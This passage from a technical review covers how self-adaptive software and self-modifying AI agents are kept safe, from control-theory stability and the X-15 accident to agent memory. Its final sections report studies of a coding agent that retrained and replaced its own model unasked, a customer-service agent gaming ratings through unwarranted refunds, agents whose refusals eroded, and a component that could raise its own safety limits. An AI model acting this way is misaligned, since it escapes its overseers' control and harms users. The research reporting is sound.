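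*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which draws on controlled simulations, suggests that users under-react to an AI system's successes and failures, so their estimate of its accuracy improves too slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment and points out that the average change in people's estimates depends on both how many people change their estimate and how far they move it. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved by two, or that one person in five moved by ten and the rest did not react. People who did not react may need to have the evidence pointed out to them, whereas those who reacted too weakly may need more of it.

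*Belief Updating and Delegation* proposes showing users a running record, such as eight of ten answers verified in this session. After an update, the record would have to restart or list each version separately. Otherwise, a long run of successes by the old version would make the new one look proven.

### Automation surprise

Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The machine then does something the person didn't expect, which human-factors researchers call an automation surprise. Suppose a drone's "continue" button normally makes it resume its search route, but makes it fly home when the battery is low. An operator who has missed the battery warning will press the button to continue the search, and the drone will leave the search area. The Lion Air pilots were worse off because their manuals did not mention the software that kept lowering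 the plane's nose.

An ordinary aircraft has a fixed set of modes that pilots can learn. In a self-adaptive system, the conditions for entering a mode can change as the system corrects its runtime model. For example, a drone might switch to its low-battery mode at 30% charge one week and at 40% the next, after updating its model to account for battery aging. A display of the current mode would help the operator predict the drone's next action, but would not show that the threshold had changed.

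When a system surprises people, they at least learn that their mental model of it is out of date. A doctor whose software receives an incompatible update gets no such signal, because a wrong prediction looks the same as a right one.

### Telling people what has changed

A notice that only announces an update gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't show them where. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared such notices with demonstrations. The 280 participants corrected a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system chose a new version of the agent that fitted the corrections better.

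One group received only a text notice, and the new version replaced the old one automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and could refuse the new one. The first of these groups watched them on the board where its members had given their corrections, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

Updates often failed to help. In the notice group, the new version did better across a range of boards in only 65% of comparisons. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Participants' final agents scored an average of 9.77 with contrasting boards, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 with notices alone. Yet people were about as satisfied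 with the familiar board as with the contrasting one, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

The notice group could not refuse updates, so its low score reflects a lack of both control and information. The contrasting board also has a practical problem, because the system found it using the scoring rule that defined a good result, and a system that has this rule could test updates and discard harmful ones without asking anyone. Where the rule is unknown, designers could show cases in which the two versions act most differently, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

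Developers could also issue what Hatherley calls update cards, which list changes in performance, training data and known limitations. A warning about new errors on elderly patients would have helped the doctor. However, a card describes the system in general, so it cannot explain why two patients with the same symptoms got different diagnoses before and after an update. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity, meaning that experts cannot tell why an update changed the system's output for the same input.

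Common explanation tools do not solve the problem of keeping up with a changing system, since they describe only the current version. A tool could compare the old and new versions, but its account would be an approximation and might reassure people about a change for the worse. Human experts also change their advice, and Hatherley accepts that this can cause similar problems. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, frequent changes to guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a doctor can ask a colleague why their advice has changed.

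### A record of past adaptations

To explain a change, a system needs a record of what it did before. *History-Aware Explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) adds such a record to the MAPE-K loop. A database stores what the system observed, each decision and whether a person or the system made it, and how well the system was meeting its goals at each moment. Users can search this history and change the priority of each goal.

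They tested the idea on a simulated network that copies data between servers to prevent loss. The managing system chooses between a cheap, fast arrangement of connections and a more reliable one with spare links. Its targets are satisfaction levels of at least 0.8 for cost, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. From step 324 of 1,000, the network began losing data packets and reliability dropped, but the system's initial priorities still led it to favour the cheap arrangement. At step 646, a user who had looked at the history gave reliability a higher priority. Average reliability then reached its target, while cost and performance got slightly worse but still met theirs.

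From the history, the user could see that the poor reliability was a lasting condition and not the usual noise, which a single snapshot would not have shown. But the test had no comparison group, so it does not show that the history led to a better or faster decision. Reliability had been poor for 322 steps when the user stepped in, and a simple alarm on the average might have caught it sooner. The evaluators were members of the research team who had developed the network software, and the test assumed an attentive, experienced and unstressed user. Someone who had never seen the system might learn much less from the same graphs.

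A history helps users more with past changes than with future ones. It can show that the system ignored packet losses under the old priorities, but users need a preview to predict what the system will do under new ones. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues provide a basic preview, a text that describes the likely relevance of a priority change before the user confirms it.

### Slowing, refusing and reversing changes

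Developers can give people time to relearn by releasing changes less often. Suppose a user handles 100 cases a week and needs 50 to adjust to an incompatible update. With weekly updates, she works with outdated knowledge half the time. With one update every four weeks, the share falls to an eighth if the larger update also takes 50 cases to learn. It probably takes more, and known faults stay in the system until the next release.

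Holding changes for a monthly release makes sense only for changes to how a system decides. The ticket shop may add and remove servers all day, and delaying those adaptations would defeat their purpose. A notice is more useful to its operator when the managing system revises the model that determines how many servers to add.

Letting users refuse a change protects them only if they can recognise a bad one. In the grid experiment, most people shown the familiar board could not. Letting users refuse changes also leaves colleagues on different versions. A developer can reverse a change for everyone, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. But people who have already adapted to the new version then have to relearn the old one.

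Software could instead choose between versions case by case. Sheng and Lu tried this by returning to the old model the 10% of requests that the new one seemed most likely to have started getting wrong. In three examples, signals based on comparing the two versions identified 27% to 31% of the new errors. Accuracy clearly improved in only one example, by 1.8 points on a programming test with 164 tasks. In the other two, the old model's mistakes cancelled out the benefit or slightly outweighed it. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

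### The cost of staying familiar

Holding back an improvement can also make a system less safe. In the example of 100 cases, the old version makes 20 errors and the new one makes 15. If people accept every recommendation, keeping the old version leads to five avoidable errors. But if they catch all the old version's errors, switching raises the team's errors from zero to eight until they learn to catch the new version's errors.

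Most teams will fall between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of the old version's errors that people catch. The team makes 20(1 − *s*) errors before the update and 8 + 7(1 − *s*) afterwards, if people keep checking the same kinds of case and judge those correctly. The two are equal when *s* is 5/13, or about 38%. The update reduces errors from the first day if *s* is lower than that, but increases them at first if *s* is higher, especially for the teams that knew the old version best. Those teams have the most to gain from a compatible update or a specific warning, while a team that rarely catches errors should usually get the more accurate version at once.

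Refusing all updates does not keep a system familiar either, because the world around it changes. In Hatherley's examples, a hospital replaces its record-keeping software and data arrive in a different format, wealthier people move into the area and bring different patterns of disease, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to seek help for a rare condition. In each case, an unchanged model may start to make errors on the kinds of patients it used to assess correctly. The doctor's rule about elderly patients would then be wrong without any update, and the developer would have no reason to notify her. A hospital therefore has to keep checking where its software makes errors, whether or not it installs new versions.

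## How adaptation is kept within set limits

A hospital that monitors its software finds errors only after they happen, so assurance has to come earlier. Assurance is evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements, including after it has adapted. In a self-adaptive system, it must therefore cover settings that nobody has chosen yet. Engineers can prove that the feedback loop's corrections settle, recheck a model of the system whenever it changes, or keep a simple controller ready to take over from a complicated one. Each approach relies on assumptions about the managed system, and several such assumptions failed together in 1967 in an aircraft with an early self-adaptive flight controller.

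### Corrections that settle down

Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, and engineers have long used it to design autopilots and industrial machinery. Cámara, Papadopoulos and colleagues note that it covers both whether a system is stable and how its measurements change as it approaches its target.

Suppose the ticket shop should process 1,000 orders a minute, because a lower rate would keep customers waiting and a higher one would overload the company that handles its payments. It is processing 900. The managing system is stable if its corrections bring the rate back towards 1,000 instead of making it swing further away. Settling time is how long the rate takes to come close to the target and stay there, for example within 5 orders a minute, which is 5% of the original gap. If the rate peaks at 1,050, the overshoot is 50 orders a minute. Steady-state error is any gap that remains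 after the rate has stopped changing.

The managing system controls the rate by changing how much processor time the shop gets. It assumes that one extra unit of processor time adds α orders a minute. Once a minute it measures the error *e*, the target minus the actual rate, and changes the processor time by

(1 − *p*) / α × *e*

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If α is correct, this removes a share 1 − *p* of the error and leaves a share *p*. With *p* = 0.5 and α = 10, an error of 100 orders leads to 5 more units of processor time, which add 50 orders and halve the error.

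The real effect of one unit may be *a* instead of α. The rate then changes by *a* × (1 − *p*) / α × *e*, so

new error = *e* − (*a*/α)(1 − *p*) × *e* = [1 − (*a*/α)(1 − *p*)] × *e*

Each round multiplies the error by the factor in square brackets. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so *a*/α must lie between 0 and 2/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.5, the upper limit is 4.

| Real effect / assumed effect | Factor | Error at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
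|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 100 | −50 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 100 | −150 | 225 | −337.5 | 506.25 |

When processor time is three times as effective as the managing system assumes, the rate overshoots by 50 orders but settles just as quickly as when the assumption is right. When it is five times as effective, each correction creates a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. A real shop would soon run out of servers or orders and then swing between too much capacity and too little.

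A higher *p* makes the loop more tolerant of errors in α but slower to correct itself. With *p* = 0.9, the loop stays stable even if the real effect is almost 20 times the assumed one. But if α is right, the error takes 29 rounds to fall below 5% of its original size, compared with 5 rounds when *p* is 0.5. No choice of *p* keeps the loop stable if *a*/α is negative. That could happen if extra shop servers overloaded a shared database, so that each added server reduced the number of orders.

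The calculation also assumes that a correction takes full effect before the next measurement. If the correction arrives one round late, the upper limit on *a*/α falls from 2/(1 − *p*) to 1/(1 − *p*), or from 4 to 2 in the example. The case with a ratio of 3 now diverges, with errors of 100, 100, −50, −200, −125, 175 and 362.5. Cloud servers can take minutes to start, so a designer who ignores the delay could prove that a loop is stable when it is unstable in practice.

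Software is harder to describe with such equations than a motor is, because its workload varies and its response is rarely linear. Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio (2014), in *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees*, try to make the method usable by people who are not control engineers. Their method automatically builds an approximate model of a program and a controller for it, then keeps updating the model during operation. In the ticket shop, this would mean correcting α as *a* changes. They applied it to three case studies from different fields. The guarantee still requires the model to stay close enough to the program's real behaviour, so a sudden change could do damage before the model is updated.

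A single setting generally cannot hold two measurements at separate targets. *Automated Control of Multiple Software Goals using Multiple Actuators*, by Maggio, Papadopoulos and colleagues, therefore deals with software that has several goals and several adjustable settings.

### Rechecking a model after every change

Many adaptations are choices between separate options, such as which sensor to switch on, and the goal may be a probability or an average. Engineers can analyse these with a probabilistic model checker, which takes a model of the system's possible states and the probabilities or rates of moving between them, and calculates whether the system meets its goal. The hospital robot's model checker instead estimated the answer from repeated simulations.

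Shevtsov, Berekmeri and colleagues point out that testing and model checking assume accurate models of how the software behaves. But designers of a self-adaptive system have only partial knowledge before release. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that leaves unknown values open in the model and fills them in during operation.

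One of the two case studies is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea, such as salinity. Operators cannot stay in contact with it during a mission, so it has to adapt by itself. It can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off. For every 10 metres it travels, it should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If several settings meet both requirements, it should pick the one that minimises a weighted sum of the energy used and the inverse of the speed.

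These invented figures illustrate the model checker's calculation. At 2 metres a second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds. Sensor A takes 5 measurements a second, 90% of them accurate enough, and uses 3 joules for each. Over the 5 seconds, it makes an average of 22.5 accurate measurements and uses 75 joules, which meets both requirements. If the sensor then slows to 3 measurements a second, the average drops to 13.5.

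The vehicle could also switch on sensor B, which takes 4 measurements a second at 4 joules each, and 80% of those measurements are accurate enough. Together the sensors would produce 29.5 accurate measurements but use 125 joules, which is too much. Alternatively, the vehicle could slow down to 1 metre a second and keep using sensor A alone. If 95% of the measurements are accurate enough at that speed, the vehicle gets 28.5 accurate measurements for 90 joules. This setting passes, so the vehicle can slow down.

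ENTRUST also uses these results in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the claim that a heating system's software is safe rests on the claims that its control and monitoring functions are each safe and that the two are independent. Simulation, testing and formal proof support these claims.

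For the underwater vehicle, engineers can provide part of the evidence before release. They check a model of the managing system to show that it cannot get stuck and that its fail-safe mode is always reachable. Claims about measurements and energy depend on how the sensors perform at sea, so the argument contains placeholders for them. Each time the vehicle adapts, the software fills the placeholders with the model checker's latest results and stores the new version. Auditors can later look up the argument that justified a setting. In a supervised system, an operator can read the argument for a major change before approving it.

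The argument holds only if the model and ENTRUST's assumptions are correct. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle works correctly and that its requirements are right. The model's structure must also be right, because the managing system fills in only the values that engineers left open. For example, algae could grow over a sensor so that it still delivers 5 measurements a second but most of them are wrong. If the model treated accuracy as depending only on the vehicle's speed, the model checker would approve the setting, and the assurance case would record that approval as evidence.

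Some of the evidence is also weaker than a proof. In the version of ENTRUST that Calinescu and colleagues built, a reusable program directly interprets the managing system's models. This avoids an error-prone translation into code, but the evidence that the program works comes from comprehensive tests.

### A simple controller in reserve

When adaptation fails, the systems in both case studies do nothing, which is safe in each case. The underwater vehicle has to stop if it cannot find a valid setting within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, so the farthest it can travel without proper measurements is the distance it covers in two seconds at top speed. The currency-trading system places no orders if it cannot find a suitable combination of services within two seconds.

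The Simplex architecture keeps a system within safe limits when its controller must keep acting. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor tracks how close the system is to a limit. When the system gets too close, the monitor transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Since safety does not depend on the complex controller, it can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. But the simple controller must be able to keep the system safe starting from any state in which it might take over, and the monitor must switch controllers before the system leaves those states.

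Suppose a neural network steers the hospital robot and the fallback is a controller that only brakes. The robot travels at *v* = 1 metre a second, needs *t* = 0.2 seconds to react, and loses *b* = 0.5 metres a second of speed every second while braking. Its stopping distance is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*) = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres

If the monitor starts the brakes whenever a wall is 1.2 metres away, the robot will stop in time regardless of the network's output. On a wet floor that halves its braking power, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop. If a person is also walking towards it at 1 metre a second, they will cover another 4.2 metres before it stops, so the monitor has to start the brakes when the person is 6.4 metres away.

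A limit that covers the worst case would make the robot safe but almost useless, since it would keep stopping in a busy corridor. A better design would slow the robot near people, because at 0.3 metres a second, its lowest speed, it needs only 0.15 metres to stop on a dry floor. It would use the emergency stop only if slowing down fails. The monitor also needs reliable information. If it depends on the same camera and software as the neural network, both may miss the same pedestrian.

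### A controller at the edge of instability

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and it may have only seconds to react. The X-15, a rocket-powered US research aircraft, flew from 1959 to 1968. After a B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 kilometres), it climbed to the edge of space and then glided back to land. Its tail surfaces steered it well in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of its path, where small rockets steered it instead.

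Engineers had to decide on the controller's gain, which is how far the control surfaces move for a given difference between the rotation the pilot orders and the rotation the aircraft achieves. A gain that suits thin air is far too high in dense air, where it can make the aircraft oscillate. The pilot could select the gain on two of the three X-15s, while the MH-96 controller on the third, X-15-3, adjusted it automatically.

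According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 controller raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In the ticket shop example, this would mean keeping the factor close to −1, where errors swing back and forth without shrinking. This method made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way throughout its flight, and the designers did not need accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics. Pilots rated the controller about as highly as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight. It was better in thin air and damped unwanted motion much earlier during the return to the atmosphere.

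The controller had only a rough way of detecting instability. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could all look like oscillation, so the controller lowered the gain when it should not have. Once, noise cut the gain so far that the pilot switched to manual control of the rockets. A large, slow signal could also overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the controller raised the gain too far and made the system unstable.

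The control surfaces could not move faster than 26 degrees a second. When the controller commanded a faster rate, they fell behind, with an effect like that of the late corrections in the ticket shop. On two flights, this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. In *Adaptive Control*, the slides for a 2018 talk, Karl Åström (2018), a leading researcher in the field, sums up the "brave era" of such designs as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" According to Åström, engineers had no stability analysis for several of these designs.

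### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 on a high-altitude mission with a full schedule of experiments. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline that begins with the launch at 10:30:07. One minute later, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required tests of this equipment under flight conditions because it was not considered critical to the flight.

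Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and later said he had lost automatic damping in pitch and roll. The aircraft was slowly turning away from its direction of flight. The data reaching the ground had become erratic, and one controller noticed that they disagreed with the radar. Yet the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was on course and looking "real good".

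The pilot's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had switched to the one pilots used only occasionally. When he took manual control of the rockets, he appears to have responded as though the instrument were in its normal mode, and he did not correct the sideways turn. He was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 at that point but forgot, according to Barshi and colleagues, who describe his workload as extremely high.

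At 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. Pitch and roll control used the same tail surfaces, so the demand in one direction left no control in the other. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew.

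Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when the malfunctions became clear. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise trace the accident to electrical, control and instrument failures combined with flaws in the design of the pilot's interface.

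X-15-3 had a fallback, since a pilot could fly it without the MH-96 controller. But Adams had to make the switch himself, with unreliable instruments and too much to do. An automatic monitor might have switched off the controller in time. It would have needed to measure the oscillation separately, because the controller's own measurement was one of the things that had failed. The monitor still would not have shown Adams that he was pointing the wrong way.

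### What a later controller could have changed

In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 with both the MH-96 and a newer adaptive controller. The newer design starts with ordinary control settings that engineers calculate in advance for ten points along the planned path. An adaptive part then compares the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model and adjusts its own parameters to reduce the difference.

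Two features keep this adaptation within limits. The first is a maximum size for the parameters. The second applies when a control surface has reached the end of its travel and the aircraft cannot do what the controller commands. The newer controller calculates how much of the error comes from this travel limit and adapts only to the rest, whereas a naive design might adapt towards even stronger commands.

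*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) returns to the accident and presents a controller of this kind based on Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov proof relies on a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. In adaptive control, this quantity typically combines the tracking error with the error in the controller's parameters. If engineers can show that it never grows, both errors stay bounded, even if the parameters never reach their true values.

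The 2008 simulation modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, went into a spin and did not recover. With the newer controller, it completed the flight, even though the useful range of the damaged surface had shrunk from 30 degrees to 6 in each direction. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

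That conclusion goes well beyond the test, which simulated a single type of failure. The real disturbance affected the controls intermittently and also disrupted the instruments. The simulation replaced the pilot with a formula that steered towards the planned path, so it could not account for a pilot misreading a display or forgetting a switch. It also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin and Adams's excessive rocking of the wings before the drift. The result shows that a later design can handle damage and saturated controls that a model of the MH-96 could not, but it does not show that Adams would have survived.

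A stability proof also doesn't establish how close a system is to instability. For ordinary controllers, engineers calculate a gain margin, which is how much stronger the system's response could become before the loop turned unstable, and a phase margin, which measures how much lag the loop could tolerate. If the managing system's assumption about processor time is correct and *p* is 0.5, the ticket shop has a gain margin of 4. But that calculation treats α as fixed. When a controller keeps changing its own parameters, the usual margins apply only after those parameters have settled.

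In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) argues that the period before an adaptive flight controller settles matters more than the period after, because an aircraft adapts most during complex manoeuvres, when it is also most likely to meet large disturbances. Dydek develops a numerical way to calculate comparable margins for this earlier period, and describes the lack of such guarantees as the main practical obstacle to putting adaptive flight controllers into service.

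### What the guarantees leave out

A proof of stability covers how a system approaches its goal, but the goal itself may be wrong. A better controller would only move the system more effectively toward the ticket shop owner's mistyped target of 20 milliseconds. ENTRUST would reject an impossible target, because no setting would pass its checks, but it would accept an achievable but harmful one. A separate limit, such as a cap on the nightly server bill, would offer some protection by containing the damage from the typing error even if nobody noticed it.

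People who respond to an adaptation can also make a stable system unstable. In the ticket shop whose processor time is three times as effective as assumed, the managing system corrects 150% of the error in the rate each round, which overshoots but settles. If an operator watching the same screen also corrects 60% of the error each round, the total correction is 210%. Either of them alone would bring the rate to its target, but together they make the error change sign and grow by a tenth every round.

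An engineer could include the operator in the calculation, but the 60% figure would be a guess. The true value might fall when the operator is tired and rise after a bad surprise. On the X-15, the pilot's commands also changed the controller's gain, so the pilot and the controller were each altering the conditions for the other.

Learned components raise a further problem because they often have no model that engineers can check. A neural network with millions of weights has no single α and no manageable list of states. Testing can partly replace proof, but it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, under the conditions it will meet in service. If the component then learns from new data, the old results no longer describe it, and strictly speaking engineers have to repeat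 the trials.

Recent work on learned adaptation tends to check individual decisions. In the 2026 study of healthcare robots by Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, slower checks confirmed an improvement in only 75% of the configurations that a fast predictor had helped to choose. A hospital that applied every recommendation would have made many changes with no confirmed benefit. The repair loop that Benecchi and colleagues published in the same year also uses a slower model, both to check new settings and to retrain the predictor when it is wrong. These checks do not require anyone to understand the learned component, but they rely on the slower model being accurate. If that model omits wet floors, for example, it may approve a setting that is dangerous on them.

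A Simplex monitor avoids part of this problem because it can react to the robot's actual speed and distance from people, regardless of what a model predicted. Engineers could combine the two methods in the hospital robot, so that it rejects settings that fail the slower check and brakes when an approved setting proves unsafe in the corridor. Both protections work only if the learned component cannot change the model that checks it, the monitor's limits or the braking controller. Otherwise, the robot could raise its own speed limit to finish more missions on time.

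## AI agents that change while in use

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or sending emails. Many agents can edit the files that guide their own later work, so often nothing separates the part that learns from the part that should check it. Language models also play a more limited role in self-adaptive systems, where they help manage another system without changing themselves.

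### Language models in the MAPE-K loop

A language model can help with every step of the loop, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. For monitoring, it can turn free-text error logs into structured data. For analysis and planning, it can work out how to use an unfamiliar component from its documentation, or suggest starting points for a search algorithm. It can also translate an engineer's plain-language description into a formal model for the shared knowledge. In the ticket shop, it could read a notice that the payment company will be slow on Friday night, which response-time measurements couldn't show in advance.

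Li and colleagues took most of their examples from general research on AI and software engineering because they found few studies at the leading conferences on self-adaptive systems. Their survey shows where a language model might help, but does not show that adding one to a loop makes the loop work better.

It also lists serious shortcomings. Language models sometimes invent facts, and they are slow and expensive to run. Attackers can manipulate them through their input text, and engineers can't easily trace why a model chose a plan. A less familiar problem is that training a model to be positive may bias its judgement. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models correctly answered that lions don't live in the ocean, but wrote that they do when reasoning with the same fact. A planner with that bias might overlook ways a plan could fail.

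The harm from a language model's mistake depends on how its output is used. If the model suggests ten server configurations and the ticket shop's response-time model tests them first, a bad suggestion wastes a little time, but one that goes straight to the execute step harms customers.

### Six things that can change

An agent that alters itself can change in more ways than a managed system with a few adjustable settings.

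| What changes | How it changes | How long it lasts | Can people inspect it? | How people can reverse it | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Messages, files and results enter the text the model works from | Until the session ends | Yes, though the text may be long | Start a new session | Any chatbot |
| Stored memory | The agent or a background process saves notes | Until a user or the software changes them | Only partly, if users see a summary | Delete the note, though its source may remain | ChatGPT, Claude Managed Agents |
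| Instructions | A developer, a user or the agent edits standing text | Until the next edit | Yes, but the effect is hard to predict | Restore the old text | OpenClaw's workflow notes |
| Tools and skills | The agent saves a program or procedure for reuse | As long as it stays in the library | Yes, but harm can hide among useful steps | Remove it from the library | Hermes |
| The agent's own program | Software rewrites the code that organises the model's work | Until the next version | Yes, for programmers | Restore the old code | AFlow, a research system |
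| Model weights | Training on feedback adjusts them | Until the next training run | Only by testing the model | Reinstall the saved weights | Cursor's Composer |

The current context counts as adaptation in deployment only when software carries it over to later tasks, because it otherwise disappears with the session.

ChatGPT's memory began as notes that users requested, but software now writes and revises the notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also drawn on past conversations. The 2026 version updates its notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one.

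Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but according to OpenAI's help pages, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT can create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, also called dreaming, for agents that companies build on its Claude models. The process reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and useful routines, and reorganises the agents' memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or approve them first.

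Cursor, which makes a coding tool, changes the model itself. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how software collects users' reactions to the current version of the Composer model, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. A bad set of weights affects everyone who receives that version, not just the one user or team that a bad memory may affect.

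Cursor's developers built this process deliberately. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own underlying model without being told to.

### Comparison with the classic design

A classic self-adaptive system has a separate managing part, a stated goal, a known set of possible changes and a runtime model. Products that change in use have some of these features.

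| System | Separate managing part | Stated goal | Known set of changes | Runtime model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | Yes | Success probability above 0.9 | Yes, a few settings within fixed ranges | Predicts the effect of each setting |
| Composer | Yes, the training and release software | A reward based on users' reactions | No, training can adjust all the weights | None described; tests check each new version |
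| ChatGPT's memory | Yes, a background process | Broad aims, such as staying current | No, a note can say almost anything | Describes the user, not the effect of a new note |
| OpenClaw | No, the agent writes its own notes | The user's current task | No, a note can say almost anything | Describes past work, not the effect of a new note |

The largest gap is that engineers cannot list in advance all the changes an agent might make. They can simulate the robot at any speed it can reach, but they cannot test every sentence an agent might write in its notes. A related problem, which Li and colleagues point out, is that agents usually store what they learn in ordinary language, while self-adaptive systems use formal models, so a model checker cannot process an agent's new skill. The guarantees available for simpler controllers therefore don't apply to these agents.

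*Continual Learning Exam*, a test of how well agents learn over a series of tasks, offers a compact way to describe what remains of the managing part. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes each change as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them, and e for its latest experience. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes, which makes it the closest equivalent of a managing system. An agent that saves a customer's address changes s. An agent that rewrites its rules for choosing which lessons to save also changes U, and the paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for lasting changes that improve how the agent makes later improvements. At that point the manager and what it manages begin to merge, as Kephart and Chess expected in 2003.

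Developers can restore some of the separation. In Claude Managed Agents, they can write down what a good result looks like and have a separate grader check the agent's work against it. The grader does not see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot influence it. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in its tests. But the grader judges the finished work, so it could approve a good report from an agent that had just saved a harmful note.

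### When experience makes an agent less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve at their work. In one experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that worked, while its weights stayed the same. In another, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the program that organises a model's work on coding exercises. The researchers asked both agents for harmful code before and after the change, and tried adding a warning to the prompt as a simple fix.

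| | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Program: refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Program: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved program, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes the most dangerous. In the memory experiment, the researchers compared the agent with one that had no memory, so the drop in refusals could have come from the content of the saved strategies or simply from the longer prompt.

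Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. It behaved safely until around the 60th. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The agent had a measurable goal, but nobody had limited how it could pursue that goal.

The other two kinds of change also caused problems. In test cases that researchers had each designed around a known weakness, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average across eight models. Models that trained on tasks they had generated became less safe even when the tasks were harmless. Extra safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

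### Risks from harmless memories

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents have similar problems. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants whose memories contained only ordinary work. Counting mistakes over time would have been misleading, because the work itself changes. One data set consisted of an Enron employee's emails, which became more sensitive as the energy company approached collapse.

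The researchers built up each assistant's memory in stages of 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions at every stage. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered unsafely with its memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several memory designs that searched widely through old material. It often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent material. The stress test used questions that had already caused violations in a pilot run, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Rates were lower for randomly chosen questions but showed the same upward trend.

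In one example, an assistant processed two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering another employee £25,000. It stored a summary in which European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which was in neither email. Deleting one of the emails would not have corrected the summary.

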